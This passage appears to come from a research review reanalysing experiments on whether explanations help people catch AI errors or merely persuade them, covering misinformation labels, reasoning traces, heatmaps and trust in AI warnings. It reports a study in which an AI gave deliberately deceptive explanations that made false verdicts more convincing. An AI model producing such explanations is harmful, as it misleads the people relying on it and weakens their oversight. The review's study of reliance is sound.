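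The outcome was sharing discernment, the difference between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones. Without labels, the difference was 0.27 points. Plain labels added 0.135 points and explained labels added 0.217. Both kinds of label clearly improved discernment, but the evidence that the explanation itself helped is weaker. Using their model, the researchers estimated a probability of about 11% that the explanation added nothing or did harm, and they say only a larger study could settle the question.

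The experiment was also a hard test for the explanation, because people in the plain-label group had read a statement about how the system worked before they began. It therefore compared reading about the system once with seeing the explanation again on every label. Many participants didn't notice the difference. When asked afterwards, people in the plain-label group were more likely to remember their labels as having an explanation than as having none.

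If false headlines are the model's baseline, as is usual, plain labels reduced willingness to share them by an estimated 0.155 points and explained labels by 0.161. This small difference hints that nearly all of any extra discernment came from greater willingness to share true headlines, which had no label. Stating the system's reliability also had its effect mainly on unlabelled headlines. In both cases people had learned something about the system as a whole, and this seems to have made a missing label more reassuring.

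People may share a headline they doubt or not share one they believe, so sharing is not the same as judging. The explanation did not work by increasing trust. Epstein and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the two groups that saw labels (p = .33).

### When the system is wrong

The flags in all of these experiments were always correct, but Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) included mistakes in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*. They asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to judge eight news items, first without help and then with a truthfulness score that supposedly came from an AI. Six of the scores were right, one presented a true item as fake, and one presented a fake item as true.

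Participants used one of three versions of a dashboard. The first showed only the score and basic details about the article. The second also highlighted emotional language and claims worth checking, and rated how hard the text was to read. The third gave a short written explanation instead. People prepared the highlights and written explanations, so these were probably better than many that an automated system would produce.

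With the AI's help, the crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, averaged over the three versions, and the journalists' rose from 88% to 89%. Anyone who followed every score would have been right on six of the eight items, or 75%, so to reach 82% the crowdworkers must have overruled at least a quarter of the wrong scores.

How much the explanations contributed is less certain. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations helped lay people most and brought them close to the journalists' level. Their supporting tests compare crowdworkers with journalists who used the same version. Journalists were significantly more accurate with the highlights (p = .02), but not with the written explanations (p = .32) or without any explanation (p = .06). Only eight to ten journalists used each version, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the crowdworkers had caught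 up.

Crowdworkers were also much more likely than journalists to accept the two wrong scores. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the written explanations led to blind trust, especially among crowdworkers. But for those two scores, they again describe a comparison between crowdworkers and journalists, not between versions of the dashboard.

If both conclusions are right, the written explanations made lay people follow the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong. A shift in criterion would produce this pattern. Because the AI was right three times out of four, following it more would raise most people's accuracy even if they became no better at spotting its mistakes. The experiment had one error of each type among eight items, so it can't separate a shift in criterion from a real gain in sensitivity.

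Both types of explanation increased the crowdworkers' trust in the system, whereas the charts on COVID-19 headlines were associated with lower trust. Explaining a warning therefore does not consistently raise or lower trust in the system.

### Reasons that agree and reasons that conflict

More recent experiments have compared different kinds of explanations. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote two explanations for each claim about COVID-19. One covered the claim's wording and structure, and the other covered its social context, such as who made it and how credible that person had been in the past. The researchers withheld the system's final verdict, but each explanation still suggested that the claim was true or that it was false.

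In their first study, 213 people judged eight claims each:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Perceived usefulness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 18.4 | |
| Content only | 73.1% | 13.0 | 4.39 |
| Social context only | 70.6% | 19.0 | 4.55 |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% | 5.0 | 5.74 |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% | 9.4 | 4.84 |

Gong and colleagues don't report separate accuracy rates for true and false claims, so we can't calculate d′ or c. A shift in criterion alone is unlikely to have raised accuracy from 58% to 85%. People could have reached 85% either by reading the claims better or by adopting the explanations' conclusions, and their scores suggest that they adopted the conclusions. With 41 people judging eight claims each, the mean and standard deviation in the fourth row are possible only if 33 people got seven claims right and eight people got six. People who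 used the reasons to think for themselves would be very unlikely to have such uniform scores.

The results for conflicting explanations fit this reading. When the two explanations pointed in opposite directions, accuracy was not significantly better than with no explanation. Some participants said the conflict made them think harder, while others relied on what they already believed. On average, participants found conflicting explanations more useful than either explanation alone, although they made far more mistakes with them.

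A second study, with participants from Mechanical Turk, confirmed the advantage of explanations that agree, for political claims as well as COVID-19 ones. However, agreement between two explanations is a helpful sign only if they are unlikely to contain the same mistake, and here the same language model wrote both.

### Percentages and types of evidence

The form of an AI's verdict may have little effect on how far people follow it. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, 537 people each rated one health-related post before and after seeing an AI assistant's assessment. The assistant gave either a true-or-false verdict or a percentage, and based its reasons on either the post's content or its context. People moved towards the assistant's view in every version, and neither the form of the verdict nor the type of reason significantly affected how far they moved or how much they trusted the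 assistant. However, they found percentages more informative than true-or-false verdicts, and reasons about content more informative than reasons about context.

The exact percentage had little influence. When the assistant leaned towards "false", people changed their minds about as much whether it put the chance that the post was true at 5% or at 40%. When it leaned towards "true", a higher figure had a small effect. The assistant always leaned towards the correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether percentages help people notice its errors.

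Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Show me the evidence*. Their 208 participants saw eight claims with an AI's verdict on each, and the AI was wrong about half of them. For each claim, participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. A second also saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as conflicts between its sources. Everyone could open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict.

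Here a wrong verdict counts as the faulty item, and declining to use it counts as a hit. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the percentages that Warren and colleagues report.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts declined (hits) | 64.5% | 60.5% | 67.9% |
| Correct verdicts declined (false alarms) | 27.2% | 23.9% | 28.6% |
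| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Criterion, c | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| People who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Sensitivity was almost the same in all three groups. People given reasons for the verdict had a slightly more accepting criterion, and people given reasons for the uncertainty had a slightly more cautious one, but the differences in how often people used the verdicts were small enough to be due to chance (p = .164). Trust didn't differ significantly either.

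The certainty percentage had a clearer effect. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. Because the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at both levels, the percentage could not help people tell which verdicts were right. Each level covered only four claims, so some of the difference may come from the claims themselves.

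Many of the people who received reasons also stopped opening all the documents. Their judgement did not suffer in this experiment, perhaps because the documents were short and one click away, and people had up to five minutes for each claim. But *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of people checking AI-generated answers against a reference text, reports that a language model's explanation of whether the text supported an answer led to quick decisions, over-reliance and lower accuracy. When people received relevant passages instead, they worked faster than with the full text and judged about as well.

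Explanations can help people both accept correct AI answers and recover from wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's help. Explanations written by a language model raised their agreement with correct AI answers from 62.5% to 89.2% and their rate of recovery after wrong answers from 27.5% to 47.5%. A shift in criterion, which would make people more or less willing to accept any AI answer, can't produce both improvements.

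## Explanations attached to an AI's own answer

An explanation attached to a warning gives reviewers reasons to doubt the item they are judging, while a chatbot's explanation of its own answer gives them reasons to accept it. The same system often writes both the answer and the explanation, so a mistake in the answer is likely to reappear in the explanation.

In most of the experiments below, a hit means rejecting a wrong AI answer and a false alarm means rejecting a right one.

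### Two accounts of what explanations do

On one account, explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader who sees the steps behind an answer can check whether any of them is wrong. She should then reject more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones, so her sensitivity (d′) should rise.

On the other account, explanations persuade the reader because fluent, detailed reasoning makes an answer sound competent whether or not it is right. She then accepts more answers, both right and wrong, so her criterion (c) should rise while her d′ stays the same. Both accounts can be partly true of the same explanation.

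*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) describes how a reader might learn from an explanation. In the experiment, people saw a picture and two possible labels, and predicted which label an image classifier had chosen. Some also saw a heatmap of the regions that had most influenced the classifier. According to the theory, people compare the heatmap with the explanation they would have given for each label, and lean towards the label that fits better. The theory's predictions correlated strongly with people's responses (0.86, where 1 is a perfect match). The experiment tested only whether people could predict the classifier's answer, which is a different skill from noticing that the answer was wrong.

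Like the reasons given for a flag, an explanation helps a reader judge whether an answer is right only if it tends to be less convincing when the answer is wrong. Suppose half of an AI's answers are right, and a reader finds the explanation convincing for 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, an answer with a convincing explanation then has a 67% chance of being right, up from 50%.

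### The same kind of answer, explained in different ways

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations on people who could not easily check the answers themselves. The study used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Its participants were high-school graduates who would know the vocabulary but mostly could not solve the problems.

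Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. Participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the problem and the answer. A second also saw the reasoning trace, the text that R1 generates before answering, and a third saw a short summary of that trace. The last two groups saw explanations that another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. For the one-sided explanation, the researchers told V3 to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. For the two-sided explanation, V3 gave reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

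| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Palod and colleagues report the acceptance rates. The d′ and c values are calculated from those rates and do not appear in their paper.

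In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's answer could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. People who also saw a reasoning trace could tell them apart about as well as people who saw a two-sided explanation (d′ of 0.57 and 0.54), but they had a looser criterion, accepting both right and wrong answers more readily. These values don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, while reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them.

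The trace made people more accepting, as the persuasion account predicts, but it also seems to have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. They accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. If the trace had only made them more willing to accept any answer, people who accepted 75% of the right answers would have accepted about 70% of the wrong ones.

In Palod and colleagues' figures, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with either the two-sided explanation or the summary of the trace than with the answer alone. However, Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided explanation as the only condition with both effects.

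They also write that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%. It was 43.9% with the one-sided explanation, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the two-sided explanation.

The two-sided explanation may still be the better choice where a wrong answer can do serious harm, because people accepted the fewest wrong answers with it. The trace has an advantage where the AI is usually right. If nine answers in ten were right and people's rates of accepting right and wrong answers stayed the same, their judgements would be correct 72% of the time with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation.

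Adding the case against an answer seems to have changed people's leaning (c) more than their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′). Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two-sided one lowered c from 0.42 to 0.19 but raised d′ only from 0.44 to 0.54. An example in the paper suggests why. R1 had solved an integral correctly, and V3 argued against the answer by listing mistakes someone might make on such a problem, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting a factor of one half. Doubts like these fit almost any answer, so they can make a reader more cautious without helping her identify the wrong answers.

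These comparisons are all uncertain because the groups were small. Each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Even if every judgement were independent, the standard error for the difference between two d′ values would be about 0.26. The largest gain over the answer alone (0.42, for the trace) could then arise by chance about one time in nine. The difference in criterion between the trace and the two-sided explanation is equally uncertain. An experiment would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference in d′ of 0.4. These results are too imprecise to rank the explanations, and they give no good reason to think that traces only persuade.

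### Helpful explanations and right answers

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The one-sided explanations, which were rated helpful most often, came from a model that had no part in producing the answer. R1 did generate the traces on the way to its answers, but Palod and colleagues cite evidence that such traces may not show how a model reaches its answer.

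These ratings also offer a way to test the two accounts, because they show whether people found the explanations for right answers more helpful. The paper's figures imply the following shares of right answers:

| Explanation and rating | Answers that were right | Answers people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, helpful | 55% | 87% |
| Trace, not helpful | 44% | 36% |
| One-sided, helpful | 51% | 69% |
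| One-sided, not helpful | 47% | 50% |

Answers were slightly more likely to be right when people rated the trace helpful, but people were much more likely to accept them. With one-sided explanations, helpfulness ratings had almost no relation to whether the answer was right, yet people still accepted far more of the answers whose explanations they rated helpful. This is better evidence of persuasion than the acceptance rates alone. But people rated the explanation after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

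Before seeing each answer, participants had also said whether they knew the solution. When they had no idea how to solve a problem, their judgements were correct 46.7% of the time with the answer alone, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, 56.7% with a two-sided one and 58.9% with the trace. When they said they knew the solution, they did best with the answer alone (80.0%) and worst with the two-sided explanation (61.5%). Arguments against a right answer may unsettle people who already know it is right, but this needs testing, because 61.5% could be as few as eight correct judgements out of thirteen.

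### Explanations for false verdicts

An explanation does the most harm when it is convincing but supports a false answer. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured this harm with 1,192 participants in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then revise the rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only "this is true" or "this is false", while the other also saw a reason. GPT-3, a language model much weaker than current ones, wrote the reasons, and the researchers selected the best of them.

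Explanations made an AI's wrong verdicts more persuasive. When the AI called a false headline true, belief in the headline rose by 0.71 points without an explanation and by a further 0.32 points with one (p = .009). Explanations also made wrong verdicts on true headlines more damaging.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, which is the claim in their title. They base this on a comparison they had not planned in advance, in which people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations. A simpler reading is that people's first ratings were probably right more often than not, so honest explanations would often have confirmed them and left little to change, while deceptive ones would more often have contradicted them.

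The trivia results also call for some caution. One of the paper's examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and presents the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. This error doesn't affect the results above, which come from the headlines.

Deceptive explanations were less persuasive when their logic was faulty. Some gave reasons that would have justified the verdict if true, while others gave reasons from which the verdict didn't follow. For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower when the logic failed (p = .02), about as much as explanations had added. Readers can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow without knowing anything about the subject, but they can't tell that a plausible premise is false unless they already know or look it up. Participants with higher scores on a test of reflective thinking weren't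 significantly less susceptible, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) examined how often explanations make people abandon their own answer. It analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. One group saw no explanation. The others saw which facts about the student had mattered most to the AI's suggestion, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or written text.

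When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. Compared with no reasons, the text multiplied the odds of switching by an estimated 6.5 and the bar chart by 4.9. The paper describes these figures as how many times as likely people were to switch, but the increase in likelihood is smaller than the increase in odds. The margins of error are also very wide (about 2 to 22 for the text).

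The text had its strongest effect on people with no previous experience of AI, who switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3% of cases) as when it was right (76.7%), a d′ of about 0.1. People with experience of AI switched in 36.9% of cases when it was wrong and 51.1% when it was right, a d′ of about 0.36. Pure persuasion would produce the pattern seen in the inexperienced group but not the one in the experienced group, though Spillner and colleagues made this comparison after the fact and did not test it statistically.

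### Sources and contradictions

Sources and visible contradictions may help readers judge an AI's answer more than the explanation's argument does. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

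Contradictions and sources help readers for different reasons. A contradiction shows that something in the text is wrong, since two incompatible statements can't both be true, but the final answer may still be correct. A source gives the reader somewhere to check a claim, though its content may not support that claim. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* notes that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help. Genuine sources also wouldn't help a reader who took their presence as proof and never opened them.

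Readers often miss contradictions between an AI's explanation and its answer, so these contradictions are an unreliable safeguard. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 answers to critical-thinking questions, each with step-by-step reasoning from GPT-5. In seven of the answers, the researchers changed only the conclusion so that it contradicted the reasoning, which meant a careful reader could catch the error without outside knowledge.

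People caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length explanations may have an advantage, but the medium group may have contained easier errors. There were seven wrong answers across the three lengths, and the researchers sorted existing answers by length instead of writing the same answer at different lengths. The more secure result is that people missed roughly half or more of the errors at every length, even though the evidence was on the screen.

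### Where explanations helped people catch errors

The strongest evidence for the informing account is the LSAT experiment described earlier, in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to agree with its correct answers and to recover from its wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* assigned 80 university students to four groups of 20. Each student answered ten questions with suggestions from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six.

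| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the people who saw the AI's explanations scored higher than the AI would have on its own (60%).

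"Recovery" here means rejecting the AI's answer and choosing the correct one. That is harder than rejecting it, so the recovery rates can't be used as hit rates to calculate d′. The explanations may have helped people more by making the questions easier to solve, for instance by setting out the structure of an argument, than by helping them notice the AI's mistakes. The paper reports the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, so one may be a misprint. A rough calculation from the recovery rates, treating each answer as independent, gives about a 1% probability of a difference this large arising by chance.

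The same paper reports quite different results for visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw the explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

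In a second experiment, with 20 people in each group, those who saw an AI's written explanations recovered from 16.2% of its wrong answers, while those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. The differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and the answers came from different AI systems. Even so, there was no sign that written explanations helped as they had with the LSAT questions.

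*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split between two groups of professionals. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers each checked 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. An AI gave every picture a quality score, and in one of two conditions a heatmap also showed where the AI located a possible defect. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, again with or without a heatmap alongside the AI's score.

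In this section, the faulty item is a wrong prediction by the AI, and a hit means that the reviewer overrules it. The d′ and c values are approximate because they are calculated from the average rates that the paper reports.

| Group | Wrong predictions overruled (hits) | Correct predictions overruled (false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% | 2.6 | 0.21 |
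| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 96.9% | 1.4% | 4.1 | 0.17 |
| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 50.8% | 17.9% | 0.94 | 0.45 |

In the factory, heatmaps greatly improved the workers' ability to tell good predictions from bad ones but hardly changed their overall tendency to follow the AI. The workers also took no longer over each picture. For the radiologists, most of the change was in this tendency, and they followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

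The radiologists nevertheless made better diagnoses with heatmaps. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, and the reported averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared 77% of the healthy X-rays with heatmaps and 68% without. Deferring more often to the AI helped because it was somewhat more accurate overall than the radiologists who saw only its score. But heatmaps shouldn't be relied on to help radiologists catch the AI's errors, because an explanation can improve the overall results while making the human reviewer less likely to catch those errors.

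### Whether the reader can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld, offers a possible reason for these mixed results. It proposes that explanations help when they let people check the AI's answer, but that few explanations do this. Palod and colleagues cite this work to explain why they chose problems their participants could not solve. If people can check an answer themselves, their judgements reveal little about the explanation.

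The proposal fits the factory experiment well. Workers had a picture of a faultless product beside the one they were inspecting, so when the heatmap marked a spot, they could compare the two in seconds. On an X-ray, a heatmap shows where to look but not whether the shadow there is a lesion. It may also show little when the AI misses a lesion, and the AI in the X-ray experiment missed 29% of them.

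It also fits the contrast between the LSAT questions and the visual puzzles. A reader can check each step of a written argument against the question. She has to turn a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes and positions before she can check it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* suggests this difference as one cause, but notes that the AI models and the quality of the explanations also differed between the two tasks.

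The exam problems should have been nearly impossible for the participants to check, yet every kind of explanation came with a higher d′ than the answer alone. This could be chance, or people may have been able to catch a slip in the algebra, or an abrupt change of direction in a trace, without being able to solve the whole problem. Yang and colleagues' theory would allow for that, since it only requires readers to have some idea of what a good solution looks like.

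People accepted many of the wrong answers with altered conclusions, even though these were as easy to check as any answer could be. This is strong evidence against the proposal if it means that checkable explanations are enough. The result is consistent with the weaker claim that explanations rarely help unless they can be checked, because readers may not check even when they can.

The idea that checkability matters may also have been fitted to the results. None of these experiments measured how checkable its explanations were before people used them, so an explanation could be called checkable just because it worked. A proper test would give everyone the same answers, with explanations that sounded equally competent but differed in how quickly a reader could confirm or refute them. If checkability is what matters, d′ should be higher when explanations are easier to check, and the criterion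 should not change.

Designers can act on the idea before that test is run. They can have the AI cite the exact passage that supports a claim, or show the evidence without arguing for an answer, so that readers can reach their own conclusions. They can also have it mark the step on which its answer depends most. A monitor that explains its verdict on an agent might link each accusation to the logged action that supports it. None of the experiments above tested such links, and a reviewer would still have to follow them.

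### Answering first, and the cost of checking

Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's can make them use the means they have to check it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can rely on the system. Spillner and colleagues summarise a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three such designs with simple explanations. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more, but people liked them less. Spillner and colleagues also cite an experiment on clinical imaging in which people who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI.

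People who agree with an AI less often don't necessarily judge better, because they may be defending an answer they have already committed to. In the student experiment, those who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it. In the first experiment with visual puzzles, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Participants in that experiment had solved only 37% of the puzzles alone, and the AI did considerably better, so many of them were probably defending wrong answers.

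The student experiment shows the same trade-off. People switched from a right first answer 34% of the time when the AI's answer was wrong (over-reliance), and kept a wrong first answer 52% of the time when the AI's was right (under-reliance). Both errors were common even though people had answered first. Because everyone in this analysis had done so, it can't show what effect the requirement itself had.

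Requiring people to answer first also does little to help when they and the AI make the same mistake. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the incorrect option, to test whether they were reading. Of the people shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction, and in all of those cases the AI had agreed with the person's first answer. Across the whole experiment, people took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them. They seem to have consulted explanations mostly to settle disagreements, so they would usually not have examined an error they shared with the AI.

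It can be sensible to skip an explanation when checking it takes too long for the reward. In the exam experiment, half of the answers were wrong and each correct judgement earned 25 cents, so a participant who accepted every answer would earn 12.5 cents per problem on average. Checking perfectly would add another 12.5 cents. The base pay was $3 for about 20 minutes, or 15 cents a minute, so even a perfect check was worth less than a minute of a participant's time, and few people could verify a hard physics problem that quickly.

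By the same reasoning, a reviewer has reason to check an answer when the expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes. That benefit is the chance that the answer is wrong, times the chance that checking will reveal the error, times the harm the error would do. An informative explanation makes checking easier or more likely to succeed, while a persuasive one makes her think the answer is less likely to be wrong, so she sees less reason to check. One explanation can do both. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, for example, people who saw reasons for the AI's verdict were less likely to open every source document.

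This may help explain why some experiments find that explanations reduce over-reliance while others find the reverse. Danry and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues as one that found a reduction. Making people spend longer on an explanation is not enough to prevent over-reliance. In the student experiment, people took about four times as long over their final answer when they had written reasons to read as when they had none, yet those without experience of AI still followed its wrong suggestions almost as often as its right ones.

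## Trust in AI and human sources, and its relation to judgement

How much weight a reader gives a warning may depend on who issued it. Fact-checking takes a lot of human labour, and an AI can check far more items. If people heed an AI's warnings as readily as a fact-checker's, platforms lose little by using AI instead. Researchers have tested whether people do by putting warnings on false headlines and varying the named source.

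### The same headlines flagged by different sources

In an early experiment by Yaqub and colleagues, warnings attributed to fact-checkers discouraged sharing far more than warnings attributed to other sources, including AI. According to NYU Tandon's press release *Researchers find that red-flagging misinformation could slow the spread of fake news* (2020), more than 1,500 US residents each saw 12 true, false or satirical headlines and said whether they would share the articles with friends. Only the false and satirical headlines carried a warning. One version read "Multiple fact-checking journalists dispute the credibility of this news", and the others replaced the journalists with "Major news outlets", "A majority of Americans" or "Computer algorithms using AI".

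The table shows how each warning changed the number of false or satirical headlines that people intended to share.

| Source named | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | −43% | −61% | −40% | −19% |
| News media | −25% | −36% | −29% | −4.5% |
| The public | −22% | −37% | −17% | −6.7% |
| AI | −22% | −40% | −16% | +8.1% |

The release gives no margins of error, so the rise among Republicans who saw the AI warning may be due to chance. The four warnings also differ in more than the source they name, because agreement among several journalists is stronger evidence against a story than the opinion of a majority of Americans, who may know nothing about it.

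Later experiments did not find the same advantage for fact-checkers. In 2022, Jia and colleagues compared labels from fact-checkers, the public and algorithms. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) reports that all three labels in that experiment were equally effective at reducing the perceived accuracy of false information among politically liberal people.

In Horne's own experiment, AI warnings did slightly better than warnings from other sources. In May 2023, 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter each saw eight posts, half of them false. They rated on five-point scales how much they trusted the information and how likely they were to share it. One group saw no warnings. For the others, every false post carried a warning from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool.

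The table gives the estimated effect of each warning on ratings of the false posts. The five-point rating scale runs from −1 to 1, so each step is worth 0.5.

| Source named | Trust in the post | Willingness to share it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −0.160 | −0.068 |
| Fact-checkers | −0.127 | −0.072 |
| Other users | −0.117 | −0.045 |
| The platform | −0.108 | −0.070 |

All four warnings significantly reduced trust in the false posts, and all but the one from other users significantly reduced willingness to share them. The AI warning lowered trust by about a third of a step, which was less than a tenth of a step more than the fact-checkers' warning. It also lowered trust significantly more than the warnings from the platform (p = .010) and other users (p = .043), but neither difference remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the abstract, Horne also calls AI the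 most effective source for reducing sharing, but the estimates for fact-checkers and the platform are slightly larger, and the differences are much too small to rank the three.

These estimates cover only the false posts, so they can't show whether people became better at telling true from false or just more suspicious. About 90% of the people who saw warnings remembered seeing some, but on average they correctly recalled only 60% of the headlines that had carried one.

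### Why the rankings conflict

The experiments measured different things. Yaqub and colleagues asked only about sharing. Their participants' most common reason for intending to share a fake story was that it was funny, and a warning that the story is false doesn't change that. In Horne's experiment, trust in the posts and willingness to share them were only weakly correlated (0.3), and most people were so reluctant to share anything that the warnings could hardly reduce sharing further.

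People may also share something after accepting that it is false. Carson et al. (2023) showed 8,235 people disinformation about how Scott Morrison, then Australia's prime minister, had responded to flood victims, and varied the source of the fact-check. Trust in fact-checking was high, but a third of participants trusted a fact-check that explicitly called the disinformation false and were still likely to engage with it.

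The results also depend on who is in the sample. Horne asked participants about the ability, benevolence and integrity of news organisations to calculate a trust score. Among people with low scores, the AI warning reduced trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the warning from fact-checkers and 0.20 for the one from other users. The platform's warning had no significant effect on this group. Among people with high scores, all four warnings worked and the AI warning had no advantage over the others.

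A significant result in one group but not the other is weak evidence that the groups differ. Horne's regression allows a better test because it estimates how much each warning's effect changed as trust in the news rose. The effect of fact-checker warnings grew with trust, while the effect of AI warnings hardly changed. Based on the reported standard errors, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. So people who distrust the news probably discount fact-checkers more than they discount AI, though the finding needs to be replicated.

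This could explain AI's small overall lead, since Horne's participants distrusted news organisations on average. A sample that trusted them more might have shown no lead. Political leaning explained less. Conservatives responded more to AI's warnings than to the platform's (p = .038), but leaning did not significantly change the effect of any warning in Horne's main test.

Attitudes to AI may also have changed. Seo and colleagues collected their data in 2018, when few participants reported high trust in a label from an algorithm, and Yaqub and colleagues published in early 2020. Horne's participants took part about six months after the release of ChatGPT, when many people had a concrete example of what an AI could do. The order of the results is consistent with people coming to regard AI more highly, but the experiments also used different headlines and wordings and measured different outcomes.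 Repeating the 2020 experiment with the same warnings would test this much better.

### An AI and an expert who disagree

On social media, a reader may see an AI's verdict alongside other people's opinions. *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that recreated this with Mechanical Turk workers. Participants judged 16 health headlines as real or fake. With each headline, they saw the judgements of three, five or seven earlier participants, and then an expert's. The researchers invented the expert's judgements and made half of them wrong. Some participants also saw an AI's verdict on every headline.

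The main outcome was truth discernment, the share of real headlines a person called real minus the share of fake headlines they called real (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate). A person who calls every headline real, or every headline fake, therefore scores zero.

An AI that was always right raised discernment by 1.04 standard deviations in the first experiment (201 participants) and 1.15 in the second (208). These effects are very large, but the benefit was smaller when the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment (373 participants), an AI that was right 80% of the time raised discernment by 0.37 standard deviations, and one that was right 55% of the time gave no benefit.

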